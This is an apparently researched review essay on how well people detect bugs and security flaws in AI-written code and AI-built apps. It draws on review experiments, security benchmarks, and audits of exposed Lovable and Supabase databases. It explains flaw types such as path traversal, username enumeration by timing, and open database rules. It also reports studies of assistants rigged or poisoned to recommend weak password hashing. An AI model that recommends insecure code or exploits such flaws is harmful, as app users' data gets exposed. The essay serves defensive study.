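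Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that reviewers can approve an AI's change while mistakenly believing they understand it, whereas programmers working without AI have to understand code to change it at all. Spinellis also says that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty. The argument is reasonable, but Spinellis applies findings from other fields to code review and presents no measurements of people reading AI-written code.

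Researchers could measure automation bias directly by giving reviewers the same faulty code with and without an AI's verdict and counting the faults they miss. The closest experiment is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. The AI's review strongly influenced the developers who received it, and they kept 89% of the issues it raised. They did not find a greater number of serious problems than developers who worked entirely by hand.

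The AI's comments steered the reviewers, but keeping a comment is a mistake only if the comment is wrong. The experiment doesn't show that reviewers found fewer serious problems with the AI's help, which would have been stronger evidence of bias. Dissanayake's participants trusted faulty work, but they had no comparison task with human-written code, so they might have trusted a colleague's work just as much.

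The eye-tracking results fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory. People looked longer at code when they thought an AI had written it, and in Tang's study they also fixed more bugs. Programmers may well distrust AI code in general and still miss a particular error because the code reads smoothly.

Nobody seems to have tested the illusion of explanatory depth directly on AI-written code. In the standard method, people rate their understanding of something, explain it in detail, and then rate their understanding again. Oertel's team collected only ratings, and 27 of 33 participants rated their understanding of the code they had made with the chatbot at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who gave higher ratings found errors faster, by about 20% per point on the scale, so their sense of understanding was at least partly accurate.

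*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that Copilot helped programmers complete tasks in an existing program without improving their understanding of it. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 13 on questions about the code. The same participant said Copilot had helped them understand the program "just a little bit, not much".

### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

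Quality did not visibly collapse. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. If a large share of the extra changes had broken the product in obvious ways, developers would probably have reverted many more of them.

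Reverts are a weak measure of hidden defects because somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. If a budget app calculates a monthly average by dividing five months of spending by twelve and nobody questions the result, nobody will revert the code. He et al. also warn that revert rates can miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

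The researchers also estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, AI raised bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had introduced, and the data don't show which. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality but they can't rule out hidden harms, which seems right.

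Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Revert rates may therefore have stayed stable because AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, because the lost human reviews had caught few serious bugs, or because undiscovered defects are accumulating.

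### How closely people check agents' changes

At that company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month, and they drew roughly 9% more human comments. The decline in review was company-wide, because the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

Public projects show a similar pattern when pull requests by agents and people are compared within the same project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. No one, human or AI, reviewed 61% of them, and people reviewed only about 16%. Much of the low rate of human review reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of those by agents and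 31% of those by people.

About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as an order to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on changes by people. Some of the rest were as slight as "thanks", so even the 30% overstates how often someone examined the code closely.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% before agents arrived, and it then fell below 30%.

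An AI reviewer can only compare code with what it knows about the program's purpose, which limits its ability to catch errors of meaning. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for dropping human review altogether, because an agent can take in whole files, all the tests and the project's history at once, then fix the problems it finds at any hour. These are real advantages, especially over a tired reviewer with twice the usual workload.

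### What reading adds for each class of error

Reading adds little to the detection of visible errors, but the code can help explain why a button is dead.

Reading helps most with errors that appear only for certain inputs. A reviewer can spot code that turns "1,200" into 1 even if no one types a comma while testing, and many of Oertel's planted errors were of this sort. But a whole app is much longer than the programs in that experiment, and a reader who skims dozens of files will probably find a smaller share of the errors.

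To catch an error of meaning, a reader who sees that the app divides by twelve must also know that this is wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on functions that broke a rule of some specialist field, such as a tax calculation that ignored brackets. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function and the model. In one experiment, a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates, and all five reviews flagged something else and marked the function correct. A banker who couldn't program might have caught the error from a plain description of the method.

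Errors that don't appear in the preview are often visible in the code or its settings. For example, a reader can check whether the couple's shared budget has any access rules. Whether reviewers notice such security flaws in practice requires separate evidence.

People who can't read code can't find defects this way themselves, and a little programming knowledge may not be enough. The beginners in Dissanayake's study could write simple scripts but fixed only one in six hidden defects. Telling a non-programmer to look over the code is therefore poor advice.

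Asking the AI how the app calculates a figure is probably more useful. If the answer is "the year's total divided by twelve", someone who has entered only five months of data can see the mistake. But the AI's description may not match the code, so the user should still work out one average by hand and compare it with the app's.

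## Experiments on whether users notice insecure code

Suppose the couple with the shared budget ask an AI for a page where they can upload photos of their receipts. *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) shows the code that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, wrote for a similar request. The page accepts files as it should, but it also lets people save files outside the upload folder, overwrite existing files and upload programs.

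A server can save an uploaded file outside the upload folder if it uses the file's name without checking it. In a file path, two dots mean the folder above, so a file named "../settings.txt" can be saved there and replace the site's own settings. Users can also overwrite files by accident. If both partners upload a "receipt.jpg", the second photo replaces the first. If an attacker can get the server to run an uploaded program, the program may be able to read or change everything the app can.

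Someone trying the page in a preview picks a photo, clicks "Upload" and sees it appear. The browser sends an ordinary file name, so this test doesn't reveal the problem with the dots. An attacker would use a different tool to send a file name they chose. The user could discover the other two flaws without programming, by uploading two different photos with the same name and then a file that isn't a photo, but few people test their own app by trying to abuse it.

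Glas and colleagues argue that inexperienced developers tend to treat working code as "good enough" and skip security checks because they don't know what to look for. Their briefing paper reports no experiments, but other teams have run some with people who can program.

### Early experiments with and without AI

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. They randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI assistant, and after exclusions 33 had one and 14 did not. Everyone could run their code and search the web, and the researchers told them the problems were related to security. The table shows the share of secure answers to the five tasks the researchers analysed.

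| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, which resembles the upload page, the program had to refuse any file outside a folder called "/safedir". The assistant's code often checked only that the path started with that name, so it would accept a request for "/safedir/../secrets.txt".

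Perry and colleagues describe the AI group's code as significantly less secure, which is true of some individual comparisons. When they combined the five tasks and accounted for experience, AI access roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). Only 14 people worked without AI, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points in that group's results.

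Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect. Their 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C. Students with AI suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without them. That is an upper limit, although *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites it as the size of the increase. Among students with AI, 63% of the bugs came from code they had written themselves and 36% from suggestions they had accepted.

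Differences between the experiments may explain much of this. C makes programmers manage memory themselves, and they make many mistakes with or without help. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) points out that this can hide an assistant's effect. Perry's C task showed no clear difference either. The tasks in which AI users did worse often depended on one choice, such as which encryption method or library to use, and many participants accepted the assistant's choice.

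The teams also measured security differently. Perry's team judged whether each answer was secure, so one bad choice of library could make the whole answer fail. Sandoval's team measured the rate of critical bugs, so the same choice might count as a single bug in a long program. Sandoval warns that the result could reverse for web apps, where typical flaws involve sign-in and database commands. Household apps are more like web apps than like a shopping list program written in C.

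Both experiments used models from OpenAI's Codex family, which are now several generations old, so the rates of insecure code in these experiments don't apply to current tools. The way people treated the code is more likely to still apply.

### Storing passwords when nobody mentions security

If an app stores its users' passwords directly, anyone who steals the database can read them. A safer app checks passwords against a stored hash, a scrambled value calculated from the password that can't practically be turned back into it. The app also adds a random value, or salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Good password hashing is also deliberately slow, which slows down guessing. Signing up and signing in look the same however the app stores passwords, so users can't detect unsafe storage from the preview.

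In the first half of 2024, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues paid 80 freelance developers to build the sign-up feature of a university social network (*The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, 2026). They randomly assigned the developers to four groups of 20. They told one group to use any AI tool they liked, one to store passwords securely, and one to do both, and gave the fourth no extra instruction. If a developer's first version left passwords readable, the researchers asked for a secure revision. They scored each version from 0 to 7, with 6 meeting industry standards.

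| Extra instruction | First versions with readable passwords | Average first score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

In an experiment with 80 developers, 32 of the 40 who were not asked for security handed in a feature that worked but left passwords readable. The 80 developers had nine years' experience on average, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Telling developers to use AI made no significant difference on its own.

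### What a request for security changes

Asking for secure storage made a large difference, whether or not the researchers also told people to use AI. The effect is clearest among developers who were told to use AI and reported doing so. Of the 14 with a working feature whose instructions didn't mention security, 12 first submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, compared with none of the 13 whose instructions did. ChatGPT was the most common tool in both groups, so the most likely reason is that people asked it for different things. However, some of the 12 may have used AI only when revising their first submission.

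A request didn't guarantee good security. Four of those 13 developers used fast hashes without a salt and scored only 1 or 2.

Yardim and colleagues also conclude that AI itself helped. In the group with both instructions, seven people didn't use AI, and six of them first submitted code that stored passwords in readable form. But these seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, so they may have paid little attention to the other instruction as well.

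The researchers also think AI helped their freelancers score higher than freelancers in a similar study from before ChatGPT. This is less convincing for the group with no extra instruction, because three of the four people in it whose first version was secure had not used AI.

Asking for a revision afterwards also worked. The researchers asked 41 developers for one and 35 made it, and the average score in the group with no extra instruction rose from 1.3 to 5.2. Late requests could become more important if AI assistants are shifting developers from preventing security problems to reacting to them, as *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) suggests.

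A general request to pay attention to security is less effective against flaws that people rarely think about. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, also from a freelancing site, to build a small web app in which users sign up, sign in and manage a list of links. They told everyone to pay attention to security. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. The table shows how many of the 138 working apps had each of five flaws.

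| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection (typed text can change a database command) | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (typed text can run as code in a visitor's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website can send commands through a signed-in visitor's browser) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

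Developers avoided an average of 1.8 flaws without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant (p = .077), though a modest benefit from AI is quite possible. Most of the apparent benefit was in password storage and SQL injection. Nineteen participants said they had taken steps against SQL injection, but only four mentioned cross-site request forgery, which affected nearly every app. Gemini may have helped most with problems developers already knew to ask about.

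Warnings about specific bad advice also fail with some people. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) studied 76 freelance developers, most of whom worked with a ChatGPT-like assistant manipulated to recommend MD5, an old hash function too weak for passwords. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines made developers more aware of security. But 32% of those told that the AI's recommendations were insecure still accepted weak code. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident about it.

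The researchers rigged the assistant to give bad advice, so this result shows how people respond to such advice, not how often an ordinary assistant gives it. The same limit applies to *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, 2023), which also found that insecure suggestions strongly influenced developers' code.

### Whether people look for security flaws

One of Perry's participants had to write code that signs a message so that a recipient can check who sent it. The AI's code didn't run at first because it didn't load a library it needed. The participant worked this out from the error messages, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the code, which was insecure. The most common flaw in this task was an unsafe source of random numbers, which doesn't stop a signature from working. This participant tested more carefully than most people who try an app in a preview, but only tested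 whether the code worked.

Yardim's team also ran a lab study in 2023, recording the screens of 21 computer science students as they built the same sign-up feature. In interviews, 14 of the students said they didn't trust AI suggestions about security, and 11 stressed the importance of checking AI output. Only two checked every piece of AI code before using it.

Students could pass over security advice even when an AI offered it unprompted. One student asked ChatGPT about validating passwords and got several suggestions, including bcrypt, a secure way to hash them. The student adopted all of them except bcrypt, and later reported having been unaware of security.

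Two other students, whose instructions did mention security, dropped bcrypt because it required an outside library. One had trouble loading it and the other preferred to do without it. Both asked ChatGPT for an alternative and got a weaker method, in one case without a salt. A library that won't load produces an error message but a weak hash doesn't, so someone who judges code by running it will tend to fix the loading problem even if that means using a weaker hash.

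In Jost's survey, 17 participants similarly said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because these were mostly correct or worked as expected, and 26 said that suggestions that didn't work had made them distrustful. Whether code works is reasonable evidence about whether an app does its job, but very weak evidence about its security. More participants (41) said they trusted suggestions they could check against their own knowledge or other sources. Jost and colleagues saw only the finished code, so they couldn't tell how often participants made these checks.

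### Confidence in insecure code

In Perry's experiment, people with AI rated the security of their answers higher on average in every task, including the four in which they did worse. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without.

Trust in the assistant was also a poor guide to whether an answer was secure. In the folder task, AI users with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant to produce secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. Sceptical people may have checked more, or people who knew more about security may have been both more sceptical and better at the task. Participants gave these ratings only at the end, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of running the code.

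Jost's larger and more recent study suggests that overconfidence doesn't depend on AI. On a seven-point scale, developers rated their app's security at 5.2 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini. The typical app had about three of the five flaws. Ratings and flaw counts can't be compared directly, but these developers clearly thought their apps were more secure than they were. They made some allowance for security being harder to judge, rating how well their apps worked higher, at 6.3 to 6.8.

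Among the freelancers in Yardim's study, six of the 41 who had stored passwords in readable form declined to revise their work. The researchers report that all six, four of whom hadn't used AI, believed the passwords were already protected in some way. Most of these mistakes involved Base64, a way of rewriting data in a limited set of characters. It turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", which anyone can reverse in seconds with a free tool, but a developer who opened the database to check might think it was encrypted.

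Developers also misjudged their own habits. Yardim's team told 40 people to store passwords securely, and 31 of them said they would have done so anyway. Of the 40 who were not told to, only six used any hashing in the first version they submitted.

### People who cannot read the code

All these participants could program. No comparable experiment seems to exist yet with non-programmers or with an app builder such as Lovable. Fawzy and colleagues write that nobody has directly measured how the gap between confidence and code quality varies with experience, but they suspect that overconfidence about security is greatest among the least experienced.

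The evidence from programmers only partly supports this. In Jost's study, people with more programming experience wrote somewhat more secure code (a correlation of 0.2), but people with security experience scored slightly lower than those without, a difference that could be due to chance. In Perry's encryption task, people without security experience copied 22% of the AI's answers, while those with it copied 9%. One of Jost's participants trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. Many non-programmers are presumably in the same position.

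Non-programmers may also face different flaws. Some current app builders, such as Google's AI Studio, can supply a sign-in system, so their users may never have to decide how to store passwords. Those users still have to decide who may see and change the data, but they can ask for this in ordinary words, for example by telling the AI that only the two partners may open the budget or its receipts.

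Yardim's results support making such a request at the start and again once the app works. Nobody has tested how well this works for non-programmers. The AI may also not carry out the request, so the second-account check is still worth doing.

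## Security audits and failures of published AI-built apps

Anyone who publishes an app has presumably decided that it works, sometimes after only a short look at the preview. Researchers get an idea of how many security flaws remain at that point by giving AI models programming tasks and testing the results (benchmarks) or by looking for flaws in apps that are already online (audits).

### Benchmarks that test both function and security

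In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) gave models 392 tasks, each pairing one of 28 kinds of server program with one of 14 software frameworks. They ran ordinary tests on each program, then tried attacks that security experts had devised beforehand. In one task, a calculator has to return 5 for "3 + 4 - 2". The attack sends a command instead of a sum to see whether the server runs it. Other checks look for unencrypted passwords in the files the program creates. About half of the working programs written by early-2025 models were insecure.

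Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from security flaws that human programmers had introduced into open-source projects. For each flaw, they took the version of the project before the fix and removed the feature containing the flaw. A coding agent then has to write the feature from a description of what it should do. The functional tests come from the project, and the security tests from the change that fixed the flaw.

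One SusVibes task is to write a password check for Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote a check that worked but replied faster for some real accounts than for usernames that didn't exist. An attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames were real, but someone signing in through a preview would have no reason to time them.

The newest of the three benchmarks, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), uses 150 real flaws in seven programming languages. For each flaw, the agent gets three separate tasks: filling in part of a file, writing whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the program. The instructions never mention security. The researchers then replay a known attack against the running program. For example, a program that imports archives may unpack ordinary ones correctly but let a specially made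 one write files outside the intended folder, which is the same weakness the receipt upload page had.

### Results for 2026 models

Many working programs are still insecure in the latest results, though the share depends heavily on the tasks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of BaxBench's 28 scenarios. When the request didn't mention security, 73 of the 84 programs worked, and attacks succeeded against 22 of those 73 (30%).

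Wu and colleagues found a much higher share of flawed code. Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the highest rate for code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, by Claude Fable 5. About two-thirds or more of each agent's working solutions therefore had a security flaw.

Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, tested both versions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an extended version of SusVibes. The figures come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* and from two posts by Compagna, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026).

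| Model and month of results | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |

Endor Labs threw out 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the project's real fix from its training data. This lowered its score for working code, while its score for secure code matched Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2's 43% therefore doesn't mean it writes safer code than Fable 5.1.

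Endor Labs benefits if AI-written code looks insecure, but its results for an older model are fairly close to those of Zhao and colleagues, who created the benchmark. With Claude 4 Sonnet and the same agent software, they found that 57.0% of solutions worked and 11.8% were also secure. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports 55.3% and 7.8%. The same leaderboard shows that models are improving, since the best score for secure code was only 24% in spring 2026.

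These percentages don't measure how many ordinary apps are insecure. Zhao's and Wu's teams chose tasks in which someone had already made a security mistake. BaxBench's small server programs are closer to household apps, but its 28 scenarios are also ones where security matters. An attacker can do far less with a simple app such as a tip calculator that stores nothing.

The benchmarks also can't show that AI is worse at security than people. The original human programmers got the security of every SusVibes feature wrong the first time, so they would have scored zero.

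### Asking for security in the benchmarks

Telling a model to avoid particular flaws makes a larger share of its working programs secure, but fewer programs may work. In one condition of the recent BaxBench runs, the model received a reminder written to match the attacks. The secure share of working programs rose from 70% to 84%, but the number of working programs fell from 73 to 58. The number that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 51 to 49.

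The paper's own system, which gives the model security requirements, did better, producing 67 working programs, 58 of which were secure. Even the simpler reminder may be worthwhile for someone who relies on a preview, because they will probably notice a broken program but not an insecure one.

Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on a policy nobody had stated. This gives the couple another reason to tell the AI who may see their receipts.

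Functional tests don't show which of an agent's solutions are secure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that finding the secure ones in Fable 5.1's run would take about $7,800 of human review, while the run itself cost $672. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, so the estimate may be high, but it would have to be more than ten times too high for the review to cost as little as the run.

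### The database flaw in Lovable's apps

The best-documented flaw in apps from an AI app builder is CVE-2025-48757, named for its entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports discovering the flaw on 20 March 2025 in apps made with Lovable.

Suppose the couple's budget app has other users and stores everyone's expenses in one database table. When the couple sign in, code in their browser requests their expenses from the database and displays only those. The request includes a public key that anyone can copy from the page's source code. A stranger can use the same key to request every expense in the table.

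The database's access rules, known as Row Level Security, determine who can read or change each row. If the rules are missing or too broad, a stranger can get everyone's records, even though the app looks the same in normal use.

The second-account check can miss this flaw too. A second user goes through the app's normal screens, which request only that user's records, so users' data looks properly separated. To find the flaw, someone has to query the database directly or inspect its rules.

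Many owners won't know there are rules to inspect. Supabase, whose databases Lovable's apps typically use, writes in a customer story that people building with Lovable "never ask for a database". It says they describe an idea and Lovable creates whatever the app needs.

The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, covers Lovable up to 15 April 2025 and describes attackers reading or writing any database table in the affected sites without signing in. *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025), by Superblocks, which sells a competing product, reports more than 170 exposed apps. A social media post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) gives the number of apps scanned as 1,645, so about 10% would have been exposed.

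Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That argument is about blame and doesn't contradict Palmer's account of how strangers could get in. It is also weak when the customer never asked for a database and the preview showed no sign of the problem.

### Audits of live apps

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the most thorough academic audit. The researchers searched GitHub for open-source apps written almost entirely by Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found 984 live web apps and audited a random sample of 200.

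Four AI auditors examined the code of each app and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Deng's team reduced these to 2,125 possible flaws. An AI agent checked whether each could be exploited, including by trying harmless attacks on the live apps, and 1,287 remained. After human review, 1,186 flaws remained, about six per app. Ninety-one percent of the apps had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws critical or high in severity. Broken access control was among the most common problems. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information.

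The 91% figure counts an app with one minor flaw the same as one that exposes medical data. The sample also had no human-built apps to compare against, and four AI auditors with plenty of computing time would probably find something wrong with many of those too. The makers had put their code on GitHub with documentation, so they may have been more technical than typical app-builder users.

A much larger investigation of exposed data in Lovable apps, by the German security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt, appeared in November 2026 (KIberblick, *Lovable-Apps*, 2026). The investigation found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 34,545 used Supabase, and 24,664 of those sent database entries to visitors who had not signed in.

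Sending entries to strangers is often harmless, as when a shop's product listings are meant to be public. But in 7,403 of the projects, the entries included email addresses. Some were public contact addresses or test data, so Crissy Field does not treat the figure as a count of confirmed leaks. Other finds are harder to excuse, such as more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and a forum with over 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages.

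Crissy Field sells security checks, and it withheld the exact faults to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore can't easily check its work, although its count did not depend on a subjective severity rating.

Two other security firms examined apps from more builders. wiwi (2026), in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*, reports that RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items, including apps made or hosted with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company information, such as medical records and customer service conversations. Escape's *Methodology* reports more than 2,000 serious flaws in roughly 4,000 Lovable apps and several hundred from other builders. Escape acknowledges that its sources, such as launch directories, may have skewed the sample.

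| What the auditors examined | What they counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 open-source apps made with Claude Code or Lovable | Apps with any security flaw | 91% |
| 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Projects sending email addresses to visitors who had not signed in | 21% |
| 1,645 Lovable apps in 2025 | Apps exposed by the database flaw | 10% |
| About 380,000 public items from several platforms | Items with sensitive company information | 1.3% |

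The shares range from 1.3% to 91% mainly because the auditors counted different things. An app can have a flaw without storing anything sensitive, and a public page may be public on purpose. The 21% and 1.3% figures are probably closer to what a worried owner wants to know, but neither is an estimate for all AI-built apps.

Lovable counts 50 million projects, so even Crissy Field's starting sample was only about 0.3% of them. Common Crawl is also more likely to include an app with public links than one a couple shares privately. Privately shared apps could be safer because few strangers find them, or less safe because nobody with security training looks at them.

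The audits also don't show what the makers had checked. According to Lovable, 80% of the people who build with it have non-technical backgrounds, but the auditors didn't record who made each app or how they tested it. Some makers may have tried every button, and others may have published a rough demo and forgotten about it. Interviewing the makers of exposed apps would help separate flaws that careful testing missed from flaws in apps nobody tested.

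### Moltbook and a fault in Lovable itself

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder vibe coded it and wrote none of the code. The site worked, but wiwi reports that the security company Wiz found that anyone could read from and write to its Supabase database.

The database held 1.5 million access tokens (codes that let software act for an account), 35,000 email addresses and many private messages between agents. A stranger could impersonate any agent on the site and change any public post. The Lovable apps affected by CVE-2025-48757 had the same general kind of failure, since strangers could read and change their data.

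The founder might never have found the flaw by testing posting and voting. Checking the database's access rules would have revealed it quickly, but the founder would have had to know to check them.

Sometimes the platform is at fault and the app's owner can do nothing. According to SoftwareSeni's *Lovable’s 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability*, in March 2025 Lovable blocked outside access to the chat histories of public projects. On 3 February 2026, while reorganizing permissions on its servers, it accidentally restored that access. Its own tests missed the mistake. Outside researchers reported the problem on 22 February and 3 March, but both reports were closed without reaching anyone who acted on them, and the fault lasted into April.

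An owner's chats with the AI are not part of the finished app, so even a security expert auditing the app would have missed this exposure. The case also shows that professional programmers can get access rules wrong, since a company with professional engineers and automated tests made a similar mistake and took weeks to fix it after the first warning.

### What the platforms changed

By November 2025, Lovable had made new projects private by default. It also offers two security scanners. The quick scan runs automatically when someone publishes an app and looks for problems such as missing access rules, according to KIberblick. The deep scan is more thorough, but the owner has to start it. Lovable warns that the scans don't guarantee complete security.

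An automatic scan suits people who don't know what to look for. Software can detect a missing rule fairly easily, but a rule can exist and still be wrong. If the budget app's rule lets any signed-in user read all expenses, a scanner can't flag it without information that each household's expenses are private. Palmer describes such mismatches between an app's logic and its database rules as a frequent cause of the 2025 flaw. The deep scan may catch more of these errors, but an owner whose app seems to work has little reason to run it.

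The changes haven't solved the problem, because Crissy Field found exposed data in pages archived long after the flaw became public in May 2025. It is unknown whether they reduced it. The 10% from 2025 and the 21% from 2026 measure different things, so they don't show that apps got worse. A fair test would run the same scan on apps created shortly before and after a change, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

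Supabase also tightened the default permissions for new projects, which protects people who have never heard of access rules. Existing tables keep their old permissions. Their owners can find exposed tables in Supabase's Security Advisor, but someone who published a budget app before the change and has had no trouble with it probably won't think to look.

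## Interfaces that help non-programmers find errors

A tool such as Supabase's Security Advisor helps only the app owners who think to open it. Several research teams have instead tried putting help on the screen where people receive the AI's work. An interface can fairly easily suggest inputs to try, but helping the user recognise a wrong result is harder, because the software lacks information about what the user wanted.

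No published experiment appears to have tested any of these designs on non-programmers who were using a live preview. Most of the experiments used short programs or spreadsheets, and many of the participants could program.

### Explaining the method in words

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu tested whether people who know a subject can find flaws in an AI's data analysis by reading an explanation of the analysis. They surveyed ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each person read an AI's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. The questions included why sales peaked on certain dates and how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200.

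The study's conditions made flaws easier to find than they would be at work. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations by hand so that they matched the code. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the top three earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some of the serious ones.

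Several of the flaws participants missed required no technical knowledge to spot. Most participants did not notice that the AI ignored holidays when it explained the sales peaks, although holidays matter a great deal in marketing. All ten missed that the AI, when asked to maximise sales, considered only values from the company's past, so it never tried a larger advertising budget than before. They were better at criticising the steps the AI showed them than at noticing what it had left out.

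Virk and Liu then surveyed 18 more people, using explanations divided into clear steps. For half of each person's tasks, the explanation also listed two alternatives to each step. The steps helped most with the pricing question, where the AI had tested only $1,000 instead of the whole range. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps without alternatives noticed this, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs in the first survey. Four of the nine who also saw alternatives noticed it.

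On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. Having more to compare may have made them think harder. With only nine people per version, chance could also explain much of the difference.

Participants saw neither code nor a running app, so the surveys can't show whether a preview would have helped. Some participants wanted something closer to a preview. A chief marketing officer complained about the lack of data or illustrations and wrote that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A chart would have been more concrete, but it can look just as convincing when the forecast is bad.

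The surveys show that knowing a subject is not enough to make someone a reliable judge of whether a program works correctly. People also have to connect what they know with the method they are reading about. A banker may well miss the mistake in a plain description of a wrong way to estimate interest rates.

### Explanations made from the code

Virk and Liu checked that their explanations matched the code, but ordinary users have no guarantee that the explanations they get will match. In the live-programming experiment, one comment described alphabetical tie-breaking that the code below it didn't implement.

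*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reduce this problem, called grounded abstraction matching. After an AI writes code for a spreadsheet, the software translates the code back into short instructions in predictable wording. In the paper's example, a user asks for average monthly sales and learns that the AI's new column is "sales divided by 12". An instruction like that would expose the budget app's wrong average. The user can edit the instructions and see how the code changes.

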